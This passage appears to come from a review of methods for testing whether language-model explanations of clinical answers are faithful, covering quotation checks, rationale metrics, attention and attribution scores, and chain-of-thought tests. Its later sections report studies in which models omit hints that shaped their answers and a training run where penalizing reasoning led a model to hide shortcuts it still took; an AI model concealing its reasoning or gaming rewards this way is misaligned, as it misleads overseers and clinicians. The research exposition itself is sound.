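Current models can copy quotations accurately, but the results depend on the model and the set-up. *Interaction-finder* (2026), a system that searches the literature for links such as those between genes and diseases, extracted about 200,000 quotations. Its matching program found 98% of them in the sources, and the system discarded the rest. But in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), which concerns interviews and documents rather than clinical questions,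 over half of the quotations from Microsoft's Copilot were altered or fabricated.

A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim. When the developers of *Interaction-finder* checked one extraction by hand for each of their 60 topics, the passage supported the stated link in 54. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines clinical claims, using another language model to judge whether the quotations support them:

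| Model | Claims supported, strict standard | Claims supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4% | 99.5% |

These figures exclude claims with no quotation that passed the word-for-word check. All three models are small, so they may not represent the best current systems. GPT-5.4 mini's strict score was 77.2% for claims under 25 words and 51.5% for those of 35 words or more, probably because longer claims assert more than the quotation covers. For example, a model might claim that "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke at an acceptable risk of bleeding" and quote the sentence with 12% and 18% as support.

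The search program guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the source. The model may still have selected the quotation to fit an answer it already had. Wallat and colleagues found this kind of post-rationalization in citations.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To test whether an answer depends on its rationale, researchers can remove text and watch what happens to the answer. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures of this kind, which *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of the field, calls widely adopted. Both start from the probability that the model gives its answer when it has the full text:

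comprehensiveness = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, full text without the rationale)

sufficiency = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, rationale alone)

Suppose the model assigns "yes" for drug A a probability of 0.90 with the full abstract, 0.55 without the highlighted sentence and 0.84 with that sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability substantially, and low sufficiency, because the probability falls little when the model sees only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means the rationale is closer to being sufficient.

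By these numbers, the highlight does fairly well. But the model still leans towards yes without the sentence reporting the trial's main result, whereas in the earlier version of the example, deleting that sentence changed the answer to no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version of the measures that counts only whether the answer changes, and the highlight would score zero for comprehensiveness on that version.

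The remaining 0.55 could come from other sentences or from what the model learned in training. Another useful test is to give the model the question without the abstract, a baseline that *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports from earlier work. If the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, the highlighted sentence raised it by only 0.04, which makes the sufficiency score of 0.06 much less impressive. Conversely, if the abstract's conclusion restates the stroke result, deleting one of the two sentences may barely lower the probability, even though the model relies heavily on the result.

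DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to systems that select passages before answering, which they regarded as "inherently faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg's examples suggest that such systems are not inherently faithful, at least if faithfulness is meant to cover the whole system.

### The objection about cut-up text

An abstract with a passage removed, or a few words on their own, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The fall from 0.90 to 0.55 might then be partly due to the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the stroke figures.

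Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. They accept that, for a given trained model, removing the text caused the fall. But they object that the model was not trained on input with text removed, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random values used to start training. A reader told that a sentence was "important" expects to find out what the model learned from its data, but may instead be seeing the effects of those chance factors.

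Their remedy was to add cut-up text to the training data. For every example in a batch, they added a copy that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same correct answer. The models became much more robust to missing words, and their accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. However, only the developer can do this. A hospital that tests a commercial model can't retrain it, and scores from a retrained copy would describe that copy rather than the model the hospital is testing.

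Another reply is to test explanations with altered inputs that still resemble the model's training data, as *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* does. For drug A, an engineer could rewrite the stroke sentence so that both groups have a rate of 18%, and the abstract would still read normally. This also seems a more natural test, because the doctor wants to know whether the answer depends on the result.

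The objection probably matters less when removing whole sentences than when removing single words, because an abstract missing one sentence still reads like an abstract. It barely applies to the final step of Jain and colleagues' method, because the answering model in that step was trained on extracts from the start.

### Agreement with human marking

Researchers can also score a rationale by its overlap with what people marked, which measures plausibility. Suppose an expert, asked about the 84-year-old, marks the sentences on stroke, bleeding and age, and the system highlights only the stroke sentence. Its one choice is correct, but it found only a third of the marked sentences, so its F1 score is 0.5. The score would be the same whether or not the model had used the stroke sentence to reach its answer.

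The two kinds of measure can give very different results. On Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much one piece of text contributes to how the model processes another. The ranking agreed with the expert marks far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014, on a scale up to 1), but removing the top-ranked words had almost no effect on the answer's probability. The model answered the questions poorly, so this result may not apply to more accurate models.

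More recent work on expert-marked evidence uses hospital notes. In the ArchEHR-QA competition, systems answer patients' questions from their records. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports 75 systems from 29 teams, some of which selected the evidence before answering. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 instead drafted answers that cited sentences from the note, then judged which sentences were essential to the drafts. This system came third at identifying evidence, with an F1 score of 62.9 out of 100 on 47 test cases. Experts had marked as essential about 59% of the sentences it selected, and it found 67% of all the sentences they had marked.

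Arvan and colleagues reason that judging which sentences a finished answer needs is easier than judging relevance in the abstract. That is plausible, but the resulting marks show which sentences would support the answer, and the model may have generated the answer for other reasons.

### MedPAIR

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compares the sentences that physician trainees and models consider relevant in 1,300 multiple-choice questions about patients. The 36 trainees were mostly advanced, and at least three worked on each question. Each trainee chose an answer, then labelled every sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. Hao and colleagues kept the labels only if the trainee had answered correctly, which excluded more than half of the 6,224 responses, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

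GPT-4o received the same instructions as the trainees and labelled the sentences. For three open models, the software ContextCite computed attribution scores, which estimate how much each sentence influenced the answer. If the trainees had marked eight sentences as highly relevant, for example, the eight with the highest scores counted as the model's selection.

Agreement with the trainees was 65.9% for Llama-70B, 56.2% for Qwen-14B, 47.7% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for Qwen-72B. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many sentences were relevant, since random choices would agree half the time if half the sentences were relevant. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurement, because Hao and colleagues say that ContextCite can misclassify a sentence's role and that models label their own evidence inconsistently. Hao and colleagues also noticed that models tended to focus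 on extreme but irrelevant laboratory values and miss subtler clues.

Hao and colleagues then removed every sentence not labelled highly relevant and asked the models the questions again. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

| Question set | Full case | Only sentences the trainees kept | Only sentences GPT-4o kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU precision medicine | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 68.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
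| MedBullets | 74.5 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4 | 41.2 | 25.2 |

Across all 1,300 questions, the trainees' selection raised accuracy from about 61% to 73%. Only trainees who knew the answer contributed labels, an advantage that a working system lacks. But GPT-4o's own selection helped about as much on three of the four sets. On MedXpertQA, selections based on the scores of Qwen-72B and Llama-70B also raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 22 to 25 points, so the trainees' expertise can't explain most of the gain there. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may be less affected by irrelevant text.

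Removing sentences also made between 1.6% and 18.5% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Hao and colleagues interpret this as reliance on spurious information. Some of that reliance may have been legitimate, since according to their own instructions a sentence of low relevance might help rule out alternatives. A system that selects sentences before answering could therefore discard some that matter, even if an expert would not highlight them.

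### Which of the clinician's needs a rationale meets

A rationale is a good way to show a doctor where a claim comes from, and the doctor has time to compare one sentence with the abstract. If tests show that the rationale is faithful, it also helps the doctor see what would change the answer. It does not show the system's confidence or, usually, the strength of the evidence.

The highlighted sentence about drug A contains no information about patients over 80, as one should expect from this method. Lei and colleagues' training objective penalizes every extra word, and a sentence that counts against "yes" does not help the system arrive at "yes". One should expect the same omission from a language model asked to quote support for its answer. A developer could ask for two further quotations, one on whom the trial enrolled and one on harms, which would supply both missing facts for this abstract.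 But a system can only mark text that exists, so it would have nothing to highlight about age if the abstract had not mentioned it.

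## Scoring which words influenced the answer: attention and attribution

Attribution methods give each piece of text a graded score, like those behind the drug A heat map, rather than marking it as in or out as a rationale does. Attention weights were an early and popular source of these scores because the model computes them anyway.

### How attention works

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its representation. An attention layer scores how well each word matches what the model is looking for, such as the question. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the representations:

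score of a word = (question vector · word vector) / √(length of the vectors)

weight of a word = exp(its score) / (sum of exp(score) over all words)

summary = sum over all words of weight × representation

In a simple model, a final layer computes the answer from this summary. Suppose the text is "fewer recurrent strokes" and the scores are 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. For simplicity, suppose each representation is a single number for how strongly it points to "yes". The table gives these numbers for two networks.

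| Word | Weight | Network that reads each word separately | Network that mixes in neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| recurrent | 0.09 | 0 | 1.1 |
| strokes | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first network, the summary is about 1.1, which the logistic function turns into a 75% probability of "yes". Swapping the weights of "recurrent" and "strokes" lowers the probability to 56%, so the large weight on "strokes" was informative. In the second network, every representation contains much of the meaning of the whole phrase. The probability starts at 74%, and the same swap moves it to 75%. A heat map would now show "recurrent" as the most important word, although the answer has hardly changed.

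Medical researchers adopted these heat maps early. RETAIN, a 2016 model that makes predictions from patients' records, used attention and was described as "interpretable" in its paper's title. A 2018 system for assigning billing codes to hospital notes offered attention scores as explanations, and its developers had people evaluate those explanations. In question answering, one system linked terms in patients' questions to terms in doctors' answers through a medical knowledge base and used attention to weight the possible paths between them. In their 2021 survey, Jin and colleagues called attention controversial but thought it provided "at least some level of explainability".

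### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the controversy with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different answer. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks that included answering questions about news articles and using hospital discharge summaries to recognise diabetes or tell acute from chronic anaemia.

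They compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if a word's representation changed slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement between the two was 0.38 to 0.47 on the clinical notes and 0.17 to 0.30 on question answering. Agreement was similarly weak when they compared attention with the effect of removing one word at a time. In a simpler network that did not mix neighbouring words, agreement with gradients was 0.68 to 0.81 on the clinical notes, as one would expect from the three-word example.

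Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found very different weights within this limit. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction. In notes from patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are nearly enough to determine it.

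Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on agreement but objected to the altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights as the rest of the network is trained, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any working model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation for an answer does not make the first one false, because an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be plausible.

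They proposed four stricter tests, all on classification tasks:

1. **Does the model need attention?** They forced all words to have equal weight. The F1 score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on a task of sorting news articles it barely moved (0.964 to 0.960). Where attention contributes nothing, its weights cannot explain much.
2. **How much do weights vary anyway?** They trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed a good deal, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found less striking.
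3. **Are the weights useful elsewhere?** They gave the weights to a simple model that read each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights.
4. **Can a whole model learn different weights?** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On diabetes it matched the original's F1 score of 0.775 with substantially different weights.

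The fourth test supports Jain and Wallace, since two equally accurate models can produce quite different heat maps. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the second model's weights further from the original and passed them to the simple model, it scored only 0.503 on diabetes, so those weights were less informative. On anaemia, however, they did as well as the original weights (0.932 against 0.931).

Trained attention weights often contain real information about which words matter for a task, and the heat maps can be plausible. But a heat map is not good evidence that the highlighted words produced a particular answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating it as the one faithful explanation. The evidence on question answering is thinner because they did not test it. They also note that randomly shuffling the weights changed the answers about news articles considerably, so for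 that task the argument from altered weights is weaker than the argument from poor agreement.

### Many layers and heads

The networks in this dispute had one attention layer, so they produced only one set of weights to display. Current language models have dozens of layers, each with many "heads" that compute their own weights. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, gives the example of 32 layers with 36 heads each. Such a model produces 1,152 weights for each pairing of an input region with a stretch of output, but a heat map can show only one number per pairing.

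Researchers usually average attention weights across heads, but the results are unreliable. In *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), averaged attention identified influential sentences nearly as well as the best method for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates why with a model that had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weights on the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging treats all three heads as equally informative.

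Later layers also work on representations that earlier layers have mixed, as in the last column of the table for the three-word example. A high weight on the position of "strokes" may therefore reflect information that came from "placebo".

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Gradients have a clearer meaning than attention weights, but they describe only the effects of very small changes to the input, and a doctor usually wants to know what would happen if a fact were absent. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one. *EviGen* (2026) uses this method to choose which parts of a hospital record a language model should cite when it explains a predicted risk of death. This raised a combined faithfulness score by 3.4 to 11.6 points across four language models, compared with choosing passages by text similarity. Gradient methods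 need access to the model's internals, so a hospital cannot use them on a model it reaches only through a company's website or programming interface.

Other methods change the input and observe the output, without looking inside the model. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. LIME removes many random combinations of words and fits a simple formula, with one number per word, to the resulting probabilities. SHAP uses similar combinations to estimate each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the words.

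The difference between leave-one-out and Shapley values matters when a text repeats information. Suppose the drug A abstract gives the stroke result in two sentences, and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.3 if both are removed. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero, because the other is still there. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the sentences can be added. The first one added raises the probability by 0.6 and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.3, and the two scores sum to the whole effect of 0.6.

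Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found the same problem in medical text when applying these methods to decision models, which return only a choice and its probability. One invented emergency note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and mentioned that he wore reading glasses. The model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. Removing "droop" lowered the probability by 0.007 and removing "glasses" lowered it by 0.005, so leave-one-out ranked them close together. SHAP ranked "slurred" first but put "ambulance" and "emergency" above "droop".

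Nobody knows for certain which words a model relied on in a note like this, so Delaunay also gave the model explicit rules to follow. A routine clinical note contained two code words, and the instructions told the model to answer "immediate" if either one appeared. The code words made up 64% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest, compared with 74% for LIME and at least 97% for SHAP. This is unusually direct evidence that SHAP can identify the words a model used, at least for a simple rule.

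The results were more modest on 40 invented triage notes. For the model that Delaunay examined most closely, about half of the top-ranked words came from the sentences with the clinical signs, compared with the third expected by chance. This overlap measures plausibility, and the shortfall could come from the model or the explanation method. A full SHAP explanation used 512 combinations of words, which took 13 to 54 seconds on short security prompts with the faster models and nearly five minutes with a slower one.

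### Which retrieved passage influenced the answer

A system that searches the literature may give the model a hundred sentences and get several paragraphs back, so scoring single words is of limited use. ContextCite scores whole sentences of the source text against one chosen statement in the answer:

1. Delete a random selection of source sentences, each with a one-in-two chance.
2. Without generating a new answer, compute the probability that the model would have produced the original statement from what remains.
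3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences were present. The fitting method pushes most sentences' scores to zero.

Thirty-two repetitions can be enough for a text of 98 sentences because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and averaged attention on news summaries and general questions.

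Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose the system answers that "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80" because it misread the sentence on enrolment. A search for supporting text would find nothing, but their method, ContextCite, should give that sentence a high score and show the doctor where the error came from.

Later methods mostly try to cut the cost or raise the accuracy:

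- *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins give scores that are less faithful to the original model.
- *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes each sentence in turn and measures how the model's predictions for the next word shift. It was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods it was compared with, though ContextCite with 32 repetitions is cheaper for texts of more than 32 sentences.
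- AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returns to attention weights but learns how far to trust each head. The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from many deletions.
- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also counts influence that passes through text the model has already written. This improved scores by 11% on average for two small models, and it seems important for any system that reasons at length before it answers.

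| Method | Extra computation for each answer | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Almost none | Internal weights |
| Gradients | One backward pass, or one per step for integrated gradients | Full internal access |
| Leave-one-out | One run per word or sentence | Probability of the answer |
| LIME and SHAP | Often hundreds of runs | Probability of the answer |
| ContextCite | 32 runs or more | Probability of a fixed piece of text |
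| AT2 | Less than one run, after costly training | Internal weights |

None of these methods works as designed if the model returns only text, which is all that users of most commercial systems see. An engineer can approximate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this multiplies the cost. Delaunay describes another workaround, TokenSHAP, which removes parts of the prompt and measures how much the wording of the reply changes. But the wording can change while the advice stays the same, and some services give slightly different replies to identical prompts.

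The easiest method is to ask the model which document mattered most. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B named the same document as leave-one-out on only 26% of 200 questions. Some of the mismatches may be due to errors in leave-one-out, which does badly when documents repeat each other, but 26% agreement is still too low to rely on the model's own report.

Even with full access, deletion can fail to show whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, they concluded that it had answered from memory. For one mid-sized model this happened in 4.6% to 16.3% of cases, depending on how far the false date was from the true one. They then tested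 whether attribution scores could identify these claims. ContextCite did no better than guessing on the one model where they ran it. Their explanation is that when a passage is deleted, the model can often produce the same claim from memory or another passage, so the claim's probability falls little whichever source the model originally used.

ContextCite's scores can still accurately predict the effect of deleting text, but a doctor might want to know something else. For drug A, an engineer could learn more by changing the stroke rates in the abstract and asking the question again. The engineer needs to see only the new answer, so this works with a commercial model as long as the engineer controls the passages. Abbas and colleagues tested general questions on fairly small open models, so the results may differ for medical evidence.

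### Reading the model's internal features

All the methods so far relate the input to the output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines the steps between them. The researchers trained a second network to break Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

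In the main medical case, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model must choose one further symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name the disease, but features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model answered, along with weaker ones for gallbladder and bile-duct disease. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead preferred to ask about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

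This is better evidence of a diagnosis inside the model than a heat map could provide, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed as expected. It also comes close to telling the American internist in the interviews which diagnoses the model had considered. But the paper covers only a handful of medical cases, and Anthropic says the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The method also traces an approximate copy of the model, which can miss part of what the original does. The 2026 work on medical text by Delaunay and in *EviGen* scores the input and does not examine features, so it cannot show whether the pre-eclampsia result is typical. For now, this is a research method that requires full access to the model, so a doctor could not request such a trace for an answer about drug A.

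### What a clinician can do with a score

Scores are most useful for finding an influence that should not be there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Similarly, a high score on the manufacturer's name in the drug A abstract would be a good reason to distrust the "yes". An engineer could then delete the name and ask the question again.

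Words with little influence can also be informative. In the drug A heat map, "80" has no colour. If the scores are accurate, the system would have given the same answer without the age limit, and the doctor with an 84-year-old patient should know that. But a method such as leave-one-out can also give a low score to an influential fact if the text states it twice. A doctor can roughly check the effect of age without scores by asking the question again for a 60-year-old patient. If the answer and its wording stay the same, the patient's age probably had little effect.

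A sensible-looking heat map is weak evidence that the answer is right. Dark colour on "12%" and "18%" means, at best, that the stroke rates influenced the "yes". The model could still have misread them, given too little weight to the bleeding, or relied on a trial that later research contradicted. The scores would look much the same in each case, so the doctor has to read the abstract and judge whether it applies to the patient.

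## Testing the reasoning a model writes out

Attribution scores take extra computation, and reading them takes some training. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, comes with almost every answer from a current language model, and any doctor can read it. The paragraph about drug A ("the benefit outweighs the risk") is a short example. Written reasoning can make an answer more accurate and still misrepresent how the model reached it.

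### Why reasoning can help and still mislead

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Written reasoning can therefore serve as working memory. Suppose a doctor asks for the total daily dose for a 62 kg patient who takes 15 mg/kg of a drug three times a day. If the model first writes that 62 × 15 = 930, it can then multiply the 930 by three. Without the written step, it would have to do both multiplications inside the network before producing the first digit of 2,790.

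However, the model can still use the question when it answers, so parts of the question can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose the doctor adds that a colleague suggested 2,500 mg. The model might write out the same arithmetic, round down "for safety" and arrive at 2,500 mg. The doctor would see a cautious calculation and no sign of the colleague's influence. Training does little to prevent this, because developers mostly reward correct answers and text that people like, and a model can produce both without listing everything that affected its answer.

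Some older systems generated the explanation separately from the answer. *Generating Explanations in Medical Question-Answering by Expectation Maximization Inference over Evidence* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) used one model to choose the answer and another to explain it. The second model received the question, the answer and some textbook passages, but no information about how the first model had chosen. The first model got about 60% of the diagnostic questions right, so about 40% of the explanations were for wrong answers. Sun and colleagues scored the explanations by their word overlap with reference explanations, which measures plausibility at best.

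Resemblance to an expert's text can be a poor measure even of plausibility. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) found that an empty explanation scored 0.31 out of 1 on one common measure of similarity. They score plausibility and faithfulness separately. In their opening example, a small model's explanation of whether surgeons should transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young patients scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness.

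### From the first tests to reasoning models

Later tests follow the approach of two papers from 2023. In one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions. Their written reasoning gave arguments about the question to support that choice and almost never mentioned the position of the correct answers in the examples.

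In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. If someone changes the 930 in the dose calculation to 900 and the model still answers 2,790, it probably did not use that line. The researchers found that the answer depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A model could pass this test and fail the one by Turpin and colleagues, because an answer can depend on every line of the reasoning and also on something the reasoning omits.

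Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to think at length before they answer, but in 2025 the reasoning these models wrote out still often omitted what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

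Some researchers think such figures make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the hint might shape the reasoning, which might then determine the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this could happen, including a hint producing one plainly illogical step or slightly biasing many sentences. The researchers regenerate the reasoning many times from different points to see where the answers begin to shift. On this view, reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. That is a fair point about the model, but incomplete reasoning can still mislead a doctor if it omits what made a wrong answer look right.

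The results also depend on what counts as disclosure. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses three language models to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the hint only to question it or check it independently does not count as disclosure, so a search for the word "hint" would give a different total.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (solutions that earn a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose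 from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The run did not involve medicine, but developers of medical systems could easily produce the same effect. If they reward reasoning that physicians rate highly, a model may learn to leave out the reasoning physicians dislike while still using it. Buyers can't assume that large companies have avoided this problem. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error affecting three of its models had exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the scoring system during training.

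Model design may also affect how much reasoning is readable. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which runs the same layers repeatedly, and that some safety experts fear this will leave less of the reasoning readable. The researcher Sebastian Raschka replies that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, though a model that does more work internally may need to write less. He adds that making a model larger would have the same effect.

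### Two medical studies that remove what the model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. In the first experiment, each model answered a question in at most five steps, and each step had to quote the question exactly. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

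This experiment removes findings from the question and lets the model write new reasoning, so it tests whether the answer depended on each quoted finding. Testing whether the answer depended on a written step would have required altering the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations were frequently unfaithful, partly because removing a quotation seemed to help more often than it did harm. For ChatGPT, removals corrected 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of the right ones. But the model had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so removals spoiled about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and corrected about 2.5 (31% of 8). Accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The high correction rate may just mean that the model had low confidence in its 8 wrong answers, so that almost any change to the text could have changed them.

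Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models, most of them small or medium-sized. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept's mention from the question, asked again, and computed a score:

score = (number of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer) / (number of cited concepts)

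Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what doctors are most likely to find on further evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Counted as a cause? |
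|---|---|---|
| Abnormal features present at birth (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Heart abnormality | Changed to "double bubble sign", a sign of a blocked bowel | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder | Changed | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score was 3/5, or 60%. The average over all models and questions was much lower, at 23.3%. Correct answers scored 21.2% and incorrect answers 39.8%, though these separate results imply an overall average closer to 25%. Incorrect answers scored higher for all six models, but for the least accurate one, OpenBioLLM, the difference could easily have been chance.

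Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox". They suggest that a model often reaches the right answer through a shortcut, such as associating sudden confusion in an elderly patient with delirium, and then adds plausible clinical language. Such a model would fail on patients who don't fit the pattern. If this explains the scores, doctors should be especially wary of the reasoning behind answers that are probably right.

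### When either of two findings is enough

Another possible explanation for the scores is that a question can contain more than one clue that is enough to identify the answer. For example, Afolabi and colleagues print a question about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Under the microscope, some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. None of the other four options would explain the silver hair or the bubbles, so a knowledgeable reader could find the answer from either.

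Suppose a model works exactly like this reader and answers "Chediak-Higashi" if it sees the hair, the bubbles or both.

| What remains in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hair and bubbles | Chediak-Higashi |
| Bubbles only | Chediak-Higashi |
| Hair only | Chediak-Higashi |
| Neither | Probably something else |

Removing the hair and the bubbles separately doesn't change the answer, so the model would score zero for both findings, even though it used both and included both in its written reasoning. Leave-one-out likewise gave a score of zero earlier to a stroke result that the abstract stated twice. The boy's case has similar repetition. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still described his several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

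This redundancy could also explain why correct answers score lower, even if the model uses every finding it cites. Questions with several strong clues are easier, so models get more of them right, and removing one clue matters least on those questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Removals that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with many clues | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 questions with few clues | 25 | 25 | 50% |

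The average score for correct answers is then (90 × 10% + 25 × 50%) / 115, or about 19%. For incorrect answers it is (10 × 10% + 25 × 50%) / 35, or about 39%. These averages are close to the 21.2% and 39.8% that Bolla and colleagues found, even though every explanation in the invented test is faithful.

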